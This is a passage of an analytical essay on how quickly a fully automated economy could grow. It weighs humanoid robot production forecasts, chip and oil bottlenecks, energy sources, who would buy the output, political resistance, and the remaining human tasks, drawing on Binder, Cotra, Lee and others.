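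They conclude that factories could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They find 5 to 10 million plausible, but more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. If factories had made 10 million robots in total and each did the work of four people, as Binder assumes, the robots would replace about 40 million workers, or roughly 1% of the world's workforce. That would be a huge new industry, but far from full automation.

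In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate in Asterisk magazine, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR thinks it more likely than not that within ten years AI could keep itself running and growing without any human help. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and self-driving cars, gives this less than a 10% chance within 20 years. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype robot with human abilities to at least 100 million cheap, easily repaired robots.

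Lee's range is less pessimistic than it sounds. If production started at 16,000 robots a year and doubled every year, making 100 million would take about twelve years. If it doubled every six months, as it has recently, it would take about six years. Denain and Rivière warn that the recent pace probably won't last, because production started from very small numbers and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing.

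He also points out that production figures don't show how long robots last. A robot that breaks down after a week may be useless, however many of them factories can make. In Binder's calculation, a $30,000 robot does about $260,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in about six weeks. If it wore out sooner, its work wouldn't cover the price of a replacement. Lee gives the example of Starship's delivery robots, which already seemed to work well six years earlier but still hadn't become common. He suspects that repairs and low profits held them back, though he says he doesn't know exactly why.

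Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware. If so, better AI could make many existing robots useful at once. Binder has some good evidence for this view. People have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the 1940s, and more recently to perform surgery, so the machines can do skilled work when a person controls them. But a hospital can afford to maintain an expensive machine, while a builder or a farmer needs one that is cheap and rarely breaks.

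### Chips, ore and oil

A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* argued that doubling the output of the most advanced chips every year might be the main obstacle. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital that industry would need, and that companies could make up for long lead times by building more chip plants.

This reply works once growth is steady. If industry grows at a continuous rate of 0.59 a year and chip plants take two years to come into use, companies have to start building enough plants today for an economy 3.3 times as large as the current one. That is expensive, but they can afford it if chip plants are a small share of all investment.

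The reply is much weaker at the beginning of a boom, because nobody started building the extra plants two years earlier. ASML and its mirror supplier, Zeiss, would also have to expand first. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* similarly suggests that chip production probably has the longest delay of the processes by which AI could improve itself. An input can be important even if it accounts for a small share of spending. Reducers, for example, are also a small industry, but a humanoid can't walk without them. Binder acknowledged that he might have missed a chip bottleneck because his tables group chips into larger industries.

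The number of chips each artificial worker needs is also very uncertain. Binder relies on an estimate of the human brain's computing power whose plausible range spans a factor of 10,000. He accepts that if AI needed a thousand times more computing power than he assumes, growth could be much slower until AI became more efficient.

Metal ores look like a smaller problem. If the economy grew to five times its present size, copper miners would have to dig lower-grade ore and use about twice as much equipment per tonne. But mining is such a small part of industry that more expensive metals would reduce the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year. Iron is plentiful, and aluminium can replace copper in most wiring.

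Oil would run short much sooner. About 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain. Binder estimates that doubling the world's stock of buildings and machines with today's methods would use 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and increasing it fivefold would use 2,500 to 3,500 billion. There is plenty of coal, but burning that much would be disastrous for the climate.

Industry would therefore have to switch largely to electricity from other sources, which need more equipment. Using cost projections for 2030, Binder finds that the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.45 with a grid of solar panels and four hours of battery storage, or to 0.50 with nuclear power. He later agreed with a reader that four hours of storage isn't enough, so 0.45 is probably too high unless panels and batteries become much cheaper.

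Binder also treats each economy as closed, so his model leaves out the extra ships needed to bring ore and fuel to countries without enough of their own. Today's shipyards would need many years to build those ships. Automated shipyards could grow along with the rest of industry, but at first a country with its own mines and energy could probably expand much faster than one that relies on imports, such as Japan.

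### Who would buy the output, and who could refuse it

Another reader asked who would want to buy a car every other day. For the first few years, most buyers would be other factories, because a fast-growing economy makes mainly machines, metals and buildings. Investors would still need to believe someone would eventually want the final products.

Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or over three doublings. But the people with the greatest unmet needs have little money, and those who lose their jobs to robots may have less than before. The families with arsenic in their wells could still lack filters while robots built a second home for someone else. Unless governments or the robots' owners shared the income, a lack of money could replace physical capacity as the limit.

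An arms race could also keep factories busy, since governments can always want more weapons than their rivals have. This growth would fit the models without making most people better off.

Voters may not accept such rapid construction. Many Americans have already voted to restrict data centres, and an industry that doubled every year would need far more land and power. Binder replies that competition would make it hard to keep refusing. If one country banned the robots, another could build them and have four times the industrial output after two years. Forethought's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, also covers this argument.

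This argument is convincing as a reason to doubt that one country would ban robots permanently, but less convincing as a reason to doubt that it would delay them. Many countries have built little or no nuclear power for decades, even though their neighbours have built it. Robots would offer a much larger advantage, so governments would probably allow them sooner. But even a one-year delay would be long compared with the doubling times in these models.

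### If some work still needs people

Binder argues that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen. He thinks that once machines can do all the work, no combination of delays and shortages can keep growth down to a few per cent a year. His calculations mostly support this, provided that people allow the factories to be built and invest a large share of the output.

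If automation were nearly complete and people still had to do only one task in twenty, Binder says, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because everyone whose job had disappeared could move to the remaining tasks. Charles Jones's figure for a similar case was only about 3.6 times, mainly because displaced workers stay idle in his formula.

Which answer is closer to the truth depends on what work is left for people. Many people could learn to carry parts between machines, but few could learn within a year to adjust a lithography machine. Lee points out that much of what chip workers know isn't in any textbook. The work would also be spread across the world. If robots can do 99% of the work at a Chilean mine, someone still has to be there to do the rest. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* argues more generally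 that AI's hardest problems limit how much it can transform the economy.

Forecasts of when full automation might arrive are even less certain than estimates of growth after it. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) imagined AI overtaking people at all tasks during 2027. They thought this stage could plausibly go up to five times faster or slower, and they later stressed that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their median forecasts were somewhat later. Binder wrote in August 2026 that current systems were not close to doing all human work, and that he had tried and failed to automate his own job.

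A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) commented that Binder's work shows that such rapid growth is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. That seems fair, since all of Binder's growth rates start from full automation.

Cotra suggests that researchers measure how close full automation is by mapping every step in making chips, power and robots, and counting how many people AI systems still depend on. She guesses that the number is now in the tens of millions. A rapid fall over the next few years would be much better evidence of an approaching industrial explosion than another improvement in the models' test scores.
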